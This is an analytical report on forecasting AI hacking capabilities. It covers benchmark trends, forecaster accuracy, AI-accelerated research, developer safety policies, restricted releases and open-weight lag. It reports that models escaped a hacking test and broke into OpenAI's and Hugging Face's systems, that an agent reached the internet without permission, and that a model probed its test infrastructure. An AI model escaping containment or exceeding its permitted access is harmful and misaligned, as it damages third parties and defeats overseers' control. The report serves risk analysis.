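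| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months on the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". This expectation was informal, but the people who held it had followed the trend more closely than almost anyone and had already seen it break once that year.

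Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence) under the conditions of the test. Those conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated security software protected the machines, but nobody was monitoring the network or responding to alarms. Zorz explains that AISI had also disabled a Windows password-protection feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. However, a human expert or a larger budget might have made the attacks more effective.

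*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, is more cautious. It reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The difference may come from different definitions of "hardened", different time limits or AISI's router mistake.

Irregular's scores on individual skills also show why the result on a whole network was hard to foresee. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 per cent on simulated network attacks and 85 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent on both. Even modest gains at the top of the scale compound over a long attack. If a break-in needed ten independent successes, it would work 20 per cent of the time with an 85 per cent chance at each step, and every time with a 100 per cent chance. The two models were nearly equal at evading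 detection (51 and 52 per cent), a skill that matters much more when someone is watching the network.

Nobody can say how many months ahead of trend the Astra models were on Zero Energy, because the test is new and has no earlier trend to compare them with. AISI had tried only three models on it, all from OpenAI. Mythos Preview or a later Claude model might have solved it months earlier, in which case the gain was sudden only for OpenAI's models, not for the field as a whole.

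### How human forecasters have done

People can use information that a trend line leaves out, such as news of a larger training run or a new method, but their record of forecasting dangerous capabilities is short and not very encouraging. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if a model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

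Most of the participants expected no model to do this before 2030. Tests that the institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Those forecasts were therefore wrong by about five years or more, on an ability that the same experts thought would multiply the risk by five. The test used written questions, so the result does not show that o3 could guide a novice through real laboratory work. Part of the experts' error seems to have come from not knowing what models could already do, and up-to-date test results would correct at least that part.

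Forecasts of benchmark scores have done better. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six methods on past data from 38 models. They then predicted a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons by human users from its release date, and its score as an agent from that rating. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, they predicted that by the start of 2026 a simple agent would solve 54 per cent of the tasks and the best agents 87 per cent.

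Anthropic reported a score of 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast for the best agents was therefore slightly too high. The forecast for simple agents was much too low, since leading models passed 70 per cent with very basic tools. On Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to solve about two thirds. Opus 4.5 solved about four fifths, and Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview had essentially reached the maximum by April 2026. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for recent gains from giving models more computing time and might be too conservative, as it proved to be for hacking.

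These cases don't establish that forecasters always underestimate progress. Large underestimates attract attention, and the SWE-bench forecast shows that even one study can have errors in both directions. For dangerous capabilities, though, the clearest misses were underestimates, the kind of error that leaves people unprepared.

### Why trends break

One cause of a break from the trend is an unusually large model. Extrapolating by date involves assuming that training compute grows steadily, but a developer can use much more for one run. If compute normally grew fivefold each year and nothing else mattered, a model trained with 2.6 times the expected amount would arrive 7 months ahead of trend. The break would be temporary if later models returned to the usual size. Outsiders could anticipate it if they knew the size of the planned run, but Anthropic has not published the training compute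 of Mythos Preview.

New training methods can change the pace of progress for longer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mainly reflect programming and mathematics, two fields well suited to reinforcement learning. A fourth, on which models work without external tools, showed no acceleration, but it had too little early data to rule one out. Progress in hacking has probably sped up too, since a computer can often check the results there as well.

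Progress from the new methods may also slow later. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, found that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing budgets and developers could no longer expand it so quickly. The argument is plausible, but the slowdown had not appeared in METR's data by November 2026. The updated results still followed an exponential path, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

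The same update shows that progress on checkable tasks does not carry over evenly to other work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a related criticism using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, at an 80 per cent success rate, were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

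Naam's figures are a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a measure of what a model can do in an ordinary workplace. They are less reassuring about attacks, where success is easier to recognise. An intruder who obtains an administrator's password knows at once that it works, whereas a research project can fail because nobody agrees on what a good result would be. Real attacks are still messier than AISI's tasks, so a model's true horizon on them probably lies between the two kinds of estimate.

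A third problem is that once models solve nearly every task in a test, their scores stop rising and forecasters lose the trend when it matters most. Harder tasks are expensive to add because testers have to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* estimates that adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each to a time-horizon test, with two people attempting each one, would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the abilities METR tracks are becoming harder to measure. If testers respond by relying on expert guesses about how long a task would take, they can keep extending the trend, but its upper end will be much less certain.

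### When AI speeds up AI research

The most serious threat to trend forecasts is that AI now helps build its successors. A fixed doubling time assumes a constant pace of progress, but a model that speeds up research makes the next model arrive sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure this speedup, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

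METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other factors were more important in late 2025.

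Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

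This uncertainty greatly affects forecasts. The next table is based on AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months and the assumption that progress in hacking speeds up by the same factor as the index.

| Speed-up | Doubling time | Growth of the time horizon in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 months | 6 times |
| 1.1 | 4.3 months | 7 times |
| 1.4 | 3.4 months | 12 times |
| 1.9 | 2.5 months | 29 times |
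| 2.9 | 1.6 months | 169 times |

The calculation is only illustrative, partly because AISI's estimate already includes a few months of the faster period. But a forecaster who accepted METR's whole range of analyses could not say whether the horizon would grow sevenfold or more than a hundredfold within a year, and those two cases would call for very different preparations.

The pace may not stay at twice the old rate either. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have become much more productive for overall progress to double. Cotra reasons that because progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast as before if computing power grows at its old rate. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing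 power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' output must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

Cotra then adjusts for good ideas becoming harder to find and estimates a gain of roughly ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally reported. If each new model raises researchers' output further, the acceleration will compound, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That depends on whether the gains outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year, but the published evidence is too limited to settle the question. The assumption that labour and experiments matter equally is also a convenient simplification.

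Forecasters changed their views quickly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years and thought it pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Mowshowitz made only small revisions, though, because he had already concluded from the companies' statements that progress was accelerating.

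Developers can also be late to recognise a change of pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders may recognise it later still. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably describe one step up at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That description no longer fit once the unreleased models were included. Anthropic therefore had the data to determine, before outside forecasters could, whether Mythos Preview was an isolated break or part of a faster trend, a question AISI had left open in the spring.

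## What developers can do with advance notice

Developers can use a forecast in more ways than anyone else because they decide what to train, how to test it and who may use it. A warning can prevent attacks only if the developer acts on it and the action reduces offensive use. Both depend heavily on timing, since some protections take months to build and others have to be in place long before release.

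### What takes time to prepare

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, examines if-then commitments, in which a company promises to have certain protections ready if a model gains a certain ability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. Karnofsky reasons that these commitments are worth the effort only for protections that are very costly or slow to build, since a company can add quick and cheap ones as soon as a risk looks plausible. The slow ones include safeguards that users cannot bypass through prompting, and security strong enough to stop determined outsiders from stealing a model's weights. In 2024, nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without making it refuse nearly everything.

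One Anthropic project gives a rough idea of the time involved. In February 2026, the company set a goal that by 1 January 2027 it would be able to find jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October, after about seven and a half months. The project covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic already had a technical approach in mind when it began.

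Two other protections, staged access and containment, need preparation. Staged access means opening a model to one group of users at a time, starting with those most likely to use it for defence. The developer has to choose these users, check who they are and agree terms with them. Containment means isolating a model from the internet and the developer's other computers during tests.

Developers need to have containment ready before the first serious test, weight security before the finished weights exist, and safeguards and staged access before release. A forecast helps with a protection only if it leaves more time before that protection's deadline than developers need to decide and prepare. A project of seven and a half months would fit within the ten months' notice that a forecast for a model with four times today's compute might give, but not within the week or so that an alarm during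 training might give.

### When a forecast is worth acting on

A simple example shows how much a forecast could be worth. Suppose the next model has a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous jump, which would cause 20 units of harm if the developer were unprepared. Preparing involves a loss of 1 unit but averts 40 per cent of the harm, leaving 12. Without a forecast, the expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 for a developer who never prepares and 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.2 for one who always does, so not preparing is slightly better.

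Suppose a forecast correctly predicts 80 per cent of jumps and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of models that do not jump, and the developer prepares only after an alarm.

| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump with an alarm | 0.08 | 13 | 1.04 |
| Jump without an alarm | 0.02 | 20 | 0.40 |
| False alarm | 0.045 | 1 | 0.045 |
| No jump and no alarm | 0.855 | 0 | 0 |

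The imperfect forecast reduces the expected cost from 2.0 to about 1.49. A perfect forecast would reduce it only to 1.3, because preparation averts less than half of the harm. If preparation averted 80 per cent of the harm, the imperfect forecast would reduce the expected cost to about 0.85. In this example, a developer would gain more from better protections than from better forecasts.

Each jump that the forecast catches saves 7 units (8 units of harm averted, minus the cost of preparing), and each false alarm wastes 1. If h is the share of jumps caught and f is the false-alarm rate, the expected cost is

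2.0 − 0.7h + 0.9f

The next table shows the result for different error rates.

| Jumps caught | 5% false alarms | 30% false alarms | 60% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.49 | 1.71 | 1.98 |
| 40% | 1.77 | 1.99 | 2.26 |
| 10% | 1.98 | 2.20 | 2.47 |

Acting on a forecast that catches 80 per cent of jumps is better for the developer than ignoring it only if the false-alarm rate is below about 62 per cent. If the forecast catches 10 per cent of jumps, the false-alarm rate must be below about 8 per cent.

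False alarms do little damage here because preparing causes only a small loss. If that loss were 5 units, perhaps because preparing meant delaying a release, the original forecast would lower the expected loss only from 2.0 to 1.99. Late alarms also reduce the forecast's benefit. If half of the correct alarms came too late to avert any harm, but the developer still prepared, the expected loss would be 1.81.

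The value of a forecast also depends on how likely a jump is. If the chance is above 12.5 per cent, always preparing is better than never preparing. Above about 40 per cent, always preparing is also better than following the forecast, because missed jumps do more harm than unnecessary preparation would. Forecasts are therefore most useful for dangers that are plausible but not yet likely.

The example includes harm to everyone, but a company may consider mainly its own losses. After an alarm, the chance of a jump is 64 per cent, so preparing averts about 5 units of expected harm at a cost of 1. A developer that considered only its own interests would not prepare if it would bear less than about a fifth of the harm, even though preparing would benefit society.

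### Thresholds and safety margins in company policies

Many developers have published policies that tie protections to capability thresholds. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a policy template for companies whose models are behind the leaders, shows how such a policy could include forecasts. The developer would use scaling laws to estimate how much training compute its models would need to cross each threshold. It would discuss these estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months and give its chief executive regular forecasts.

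Before training a larger version of a leading model, the developer would also write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the next step will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary protections. An outside party would have to approve the safety case. The developer would repeat its full tests whenever a model used at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months in case elicitation had improved. If it could not confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security was adequate, it would halt further development. The document is a template for commitments a company could make and does not describe any company's actual practice.

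METR's template sets its warning thresholds low to leave a safety margin. The right margin depends on how much models might improve between tests. Suppose hacking becomes dangerous at a time horizon of eight hours, and a developer tests every six months. If horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow 2.4-fold between tests, so a warning level of 3.3 hours would be low enough. But if a model could arrive 7 months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did on Epoch AI's index, the warning level would have to be about 71 minutes, and for a model 13 months ahead, 29 minutes. Choosing a margin therefore requires a forecast of the largest likely jump, and a very cautious choice would trigger the warning for almost every new model.

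Most published policies are much vaguer than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

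Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should specify protections in advance and build safety margins into their thresholds, because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. But companies tended to promise to develop protections later, and used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. These scores measure what companies have written, and a company can do more or less than its policy promises. Some laws now require large developers to publish such policies, but vague promises still make it hard to predict whether a forecast will lead to action.

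Competition makes firm promises harder to keep. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. One executive argued that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company reasons that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

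The decision example supports part of this reasoning. One company's preparation averts less harm if a competitor soon releases a similar model without safeguards. In the example, following the forecast is not worthwhile if preparation averts less than about 8 per cent of the harm. However, the new policy also leaves Anthropic freer to carry on after a correct warning. Anthropic says it originally planned to use evidence of a crossed threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act, which would partly solve the problem of acting alone.

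### OpenAI's warning of December 2025

OpenAI has used rising test scores as a reason to prepare early. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises where the goal is to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI expected this progress to continue, so it decided to plan as though each new model could reach "High" cyber capability. It defines a High model as one that can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

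OpenAI did not give a probability or a date, and Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* notes that the company did not specify which types of model might pose the risk either. Its statement was more a decision to prepare every time than a forecast. In the example above, that is the best policy when a dangerous jump is likely enough, which was a reasonable judgement after such a rapid rise in scores.

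The scores were not enough to predict a precise date. If progress followed an S-shaped curve, three more months at the same rate would have raised the score from 76 to about 96 per cent, close to the maximum, but a high score on exercises is not enough to predict when a model will be able to attack well-defended systems.

OpenAI listed several preparations. It was training models to refuse clear requests for abuse, and its monitoring systems could block an output or send a request to a less capable model. Outside experts tried to get past its protections. It also planned tiered access for defenders and was testing Aardvark, an agent that finds and fixes software flaws. Some of this work had begun before the warning, so it is unclear how much OpenAI did differently because it expected a High model.

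Axios reports that OpenAI had issued a similar warning about biological weapons in June 2025, and that ChatGPT Agent, released in July, reached the High level for that risk. A month would have been too little time to build any protection that OpenAI had not already started.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Under Anthropic's policy, expected progress can trigger the threshold for AI that automates research or greatly speeds it up, including research on AI itself. This threshold matters for hacking because faster progress would shorten the lead time for every dangerous ability. To consider it met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress that it would see without significant help from AI. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

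Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. If models normally improved ninefold a year on a measure that combines compute and efficiency, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year to double that rate.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. In a filing to US financial regulators, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner explains that a company that waits for benchmarks to show faster progress will act late, because the research behind the new models is already finished by then.

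Outsiders cannot evaluate Anthropic's forecast, because the filing does not specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment of its research.

The forecast may also have come too late to give much warning. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report that progress was already 1.97 times the normal rate. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Cotra read METR's later assessment as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it, four days before the company announced its decision. Anthropic had acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had once identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

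Under the policy, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research at this threshold, keep complete records of critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by its own models. It also plans to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic had reached the jailbreak goal for chemical and biological weapons five weeks before the announcement. That was early enough if the company crossed the threshold in November, but almost three months late if it crossed in mid-July. In the filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision.

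### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

The restricted release of Mythos Preview is the best-known case of a developer keeping a dangerous capability from the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model shows that an early warning contributed, but that tests led to the decision to restrict the release.

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would have very strong general abilities. For the first time, Anthropic reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, to check that it would not damage internal systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Tests then showed how much its hacking ability had improved. It could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

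Anthropic cites these findings as its reason for restricting access to the model. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, it announced that only selected organisations that maintain important software could use the model, and only for cybersecurity. Its scaling policy did not require these restrictions.

With a forecast of the hacking jump, Anthropic could have chosen its partners and agreed terms before the model was ready, so that the partners could start repairing software in late February instead of April. It might also have held a longer internal review. Early internal versions of the model occasionally took reckless actions, and Anthropic discovered some problems in its safety processes only after it started using the model.

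### Whether testing could replace forecasting

One could also use Mythos Preview to argue against forecasting. A developer controls its own release date, so it can test the finished model, keep it private if the results are worrying, and take as long as it needs to build safeguards. A test measures the actual model, whereas a forecast can be badly wrong. A developer could apparently manage without a forecast if it left a large enough safety margin for tests that fail to bring out the model's full capabilities.

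For a general release, this objection is largely right, because a developer that is willing to wait does not need to know months ahead what a test will show. A forecast still shortens the wait, because the developer can build safeguards while the model is in training. A company that starts building them only after the test may have to hold back a finished product for many months while competitors sell theirs, and it will be under pressure to release early.

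But testing comes too late for several other protections. Attackers can steal weights as soon as they exist, so under METR's template, developers should have adequate security before they create a model that reaches a threshold. A developer can do this only if it predicts when a model will reach the threshold or always keeps its security at the highest level. Staff may also use the model internally for weeks before release, as they did with Mythos Preview. Testing hacking ability is itself dangerous if the model can escape the test environment.

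Supporters of testing can answer that a developer should treat every large new model as dangerous from the start and test its checkpoints in strict isolation. For hacking, this is probably the better policy now, because recent models have been dangerous so often that missing a warning would do more harm than taking unnecessary precautions. But the developer still has to decide how strong to make the isolation, and that depends on how capable it expects the next model to be.

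### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 shows that models can cause harm before release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full abilities in a hacking test, and the models escaped from the test and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of this activity to an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. A policy that required tests only before release would not have covered that model.

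The models' ability to carry out such an attack should not have been a surprise. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that benchmarks and expert tests had already led Epoch to expect it of leading models without safeguards. AISI had found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved, could both consistently take over a simulated company network. Irregular had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

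AISI had already described related behaviour. When testers accidentally gave a model an impossible task, it tried to reach the systems running the test and set off a security alert. Epoch AI published its argument the day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident, so hindsight may have made it look more predictable than it was. Epoch AI also accepts that the details would have been hard to predict.

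OpenAI also had its own warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted security staff to unusual activity, which they traced to a hacking test. The staff on duty advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After a more serious problem in early July, OpenAI made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July.

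OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first observed breach of its rules and the attack on Hugging Face. But the leaders who handled the early-July problem did not understand how significant the agents' behaviour was. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

A more accurate forecast of hacking ability would probably not have prevented the incident. OpenAI had been planning for High models since December, and its published list of protections had included monitoring and controls on outgoing connections. But its containment was too weak for the models it was testing, and the company did not stop the tests in time despite the warnings. A forecast of ability also does not show whether a model will try to leave its test environment. To anticipate that, developers need to study how models behave when they get stuck, as AISI did by accident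 with its impossible task.

In response to the incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, delayed its leading reinforcement-learning runs and began building more isolated test environments. It also restricted internet access, tightened control over weights and devoted more computing power to monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI gave the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, as a separate reason for the stronger protections. Preparing for Astra is a clearer example of using advance notice than responding to the incident. Astra's later success against AISI's hardest simulated network suggests that the concern was justified.

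### How long restricted access helps

Even timely action by a developer may not reduce offensive use for long. Epoch AI expects that the strongest models have so far mostly helped cybersecurity, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to the models' most dangerous skills. It cites the many serious flaws that organisations have disclosed and repaired. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since nobody can observe how many attacks an unrestricted release would have caused.

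Attackers can also wait for other developers to catch up. AISI and Irregular estimated that GLM 5.2, whose weights anyone can download, had hacking abilities between those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, restricting access to it would have delayed attackers by about half a year. Epoch AI cautions that the gap could differ for models that broke from the trend. By August 2026, OpenAI expected many models from other developers, including freely available ones, to soon have abilities comparable to those behind the Hugging Face incident.

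A developer acting alone can therefore delay the spread of a capability but usually cannot prevent it. The delay can prevent attacks while it lasts, and some later ones if the owners of vulnerable software fix it in the meantime.

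## What governments and defenders can do with advance notice

A developer's restrictions give other people time to prepare. Governments can use that time to run tests, issue warnings and make emergency plans, and the owners of vulnerable systems can use it to fix them. Neither group decides which models companies train, so both have to plan for capabilities that will probably reach attackers eventually.

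### Forecasting arrival and forecasting spread

Public bodies need to know when a leading developer will first reach a capability and when models that attackers can easily obtain will match it. Capabilities spread mainly through open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

A capability's spread to other developers is probably easier to forecast than its first appearance. Once one model has the capability, rivals know that it is possible and what to aim for, and forecasters can estimate the delay from how long rivals took to match earlier models.

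The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), gives another reason to expect capabilities to spread. Each new best model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of reproducing a given level of performance falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a powerful home computer only a couple of years later. A policy meant to keep attackers from using a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, therefore has to cover more and more people and machines. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute similarly points out that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and were enforceable partly because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

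Toner proposes that governments treat the gap between leading and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which they know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could use it to help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, encourage new defensive tools and plan for recovery after major attacks. To defend against biological weapons, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case for adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that controlling the development and spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also impedes beneficial uses.

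A better forecast lengthens the buffer because the buffer starts when the danger becomes clear, which can be before any model has the capability:

buffer = (t₁ − t₀) + (t₂ − t₁)

Let t₀ be the date of a forecast clear enough to act on, t₁ the date of the first capable model, and t₂ the date when such models are widely available. The forecast's lead time is t₁ − t₀, and the lag before others catch up is t₂ − t₁. Suppose the lag is six months and a government needs four months to decide and find money. Without a forecast, it has two months left for the work itself. A forecast ten months before the first capable model increases the time for that work to twelve months.

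Toner doubts that this will always be enough. The necessary changes may be too hard to make in time, or progress may be so fast that several new threats arrive together. Someone may also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In that case there would be no lag, and only a forecast could help.

### How far behind open-weight models are at hacking

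AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows that the lag between open-weight and closed models has shortened. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 performed like closed models released six to ten months earlier, while the lag for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is four to seven months. AISI calls this lag preparation time for defenders but, like Epoch AI, does not assume that it will be the same for the capability jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

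The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Defenders therefore had at most four days between the official assessment and the planned release of the weights.

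The evaluators found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, it never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

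The size of the lag depends on which result one uses. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that the next best model managed when AISI first tested Mythos Preview, which suggests that Kimi K3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview. But it also completed the entire attack in one of ten attempts, and it was released only 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack. One success in ten is weak evidence about reliability, since it is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, but it shows that the capability was no longer confined to closed models.

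The comparison may also overstate how available the closed American models are to attackers. UK AISI and CAISI switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, and that it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did less well on longer attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it was behind the leading models.

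*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks to estimate GLM-5.3's lag. The next table compares this estimate with others, including two for general ability, one from Epoch AI and one from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

| Ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
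| Simulated networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Index of hacking benchmarks (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | leading models from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Barry's figure, counted back from August, places GLM-5.3 at the level of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Yet Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded in late September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting unrestricted rivals as dangerous. Both conclusions can still be right if GLM-5.3 can build the same kinds of attack as Mythos Preview, but less reliably or against fewer targets.

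These results allow a rough check on forecasts of spread. AISI's latest range of 4 to 7 months would have put a match for Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, which fits Anthropic's judgement. However, AISI published that range only in July, so nobody could have used it in April. The older range of 6 to 10 months would have pointed to October at the earliest. That would have been off by a couple of months, a much smaller error than the one from extending AISI's trend lines to Mythos Preview itself.

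### Whether defenders can repair systems in time

According to Fasano and colleagues, selected organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during the head start that Anthropic created by restricting Mythos Preview. This is the clearest sign that a delay can be useful, but finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's owner writes a fix and users install it.

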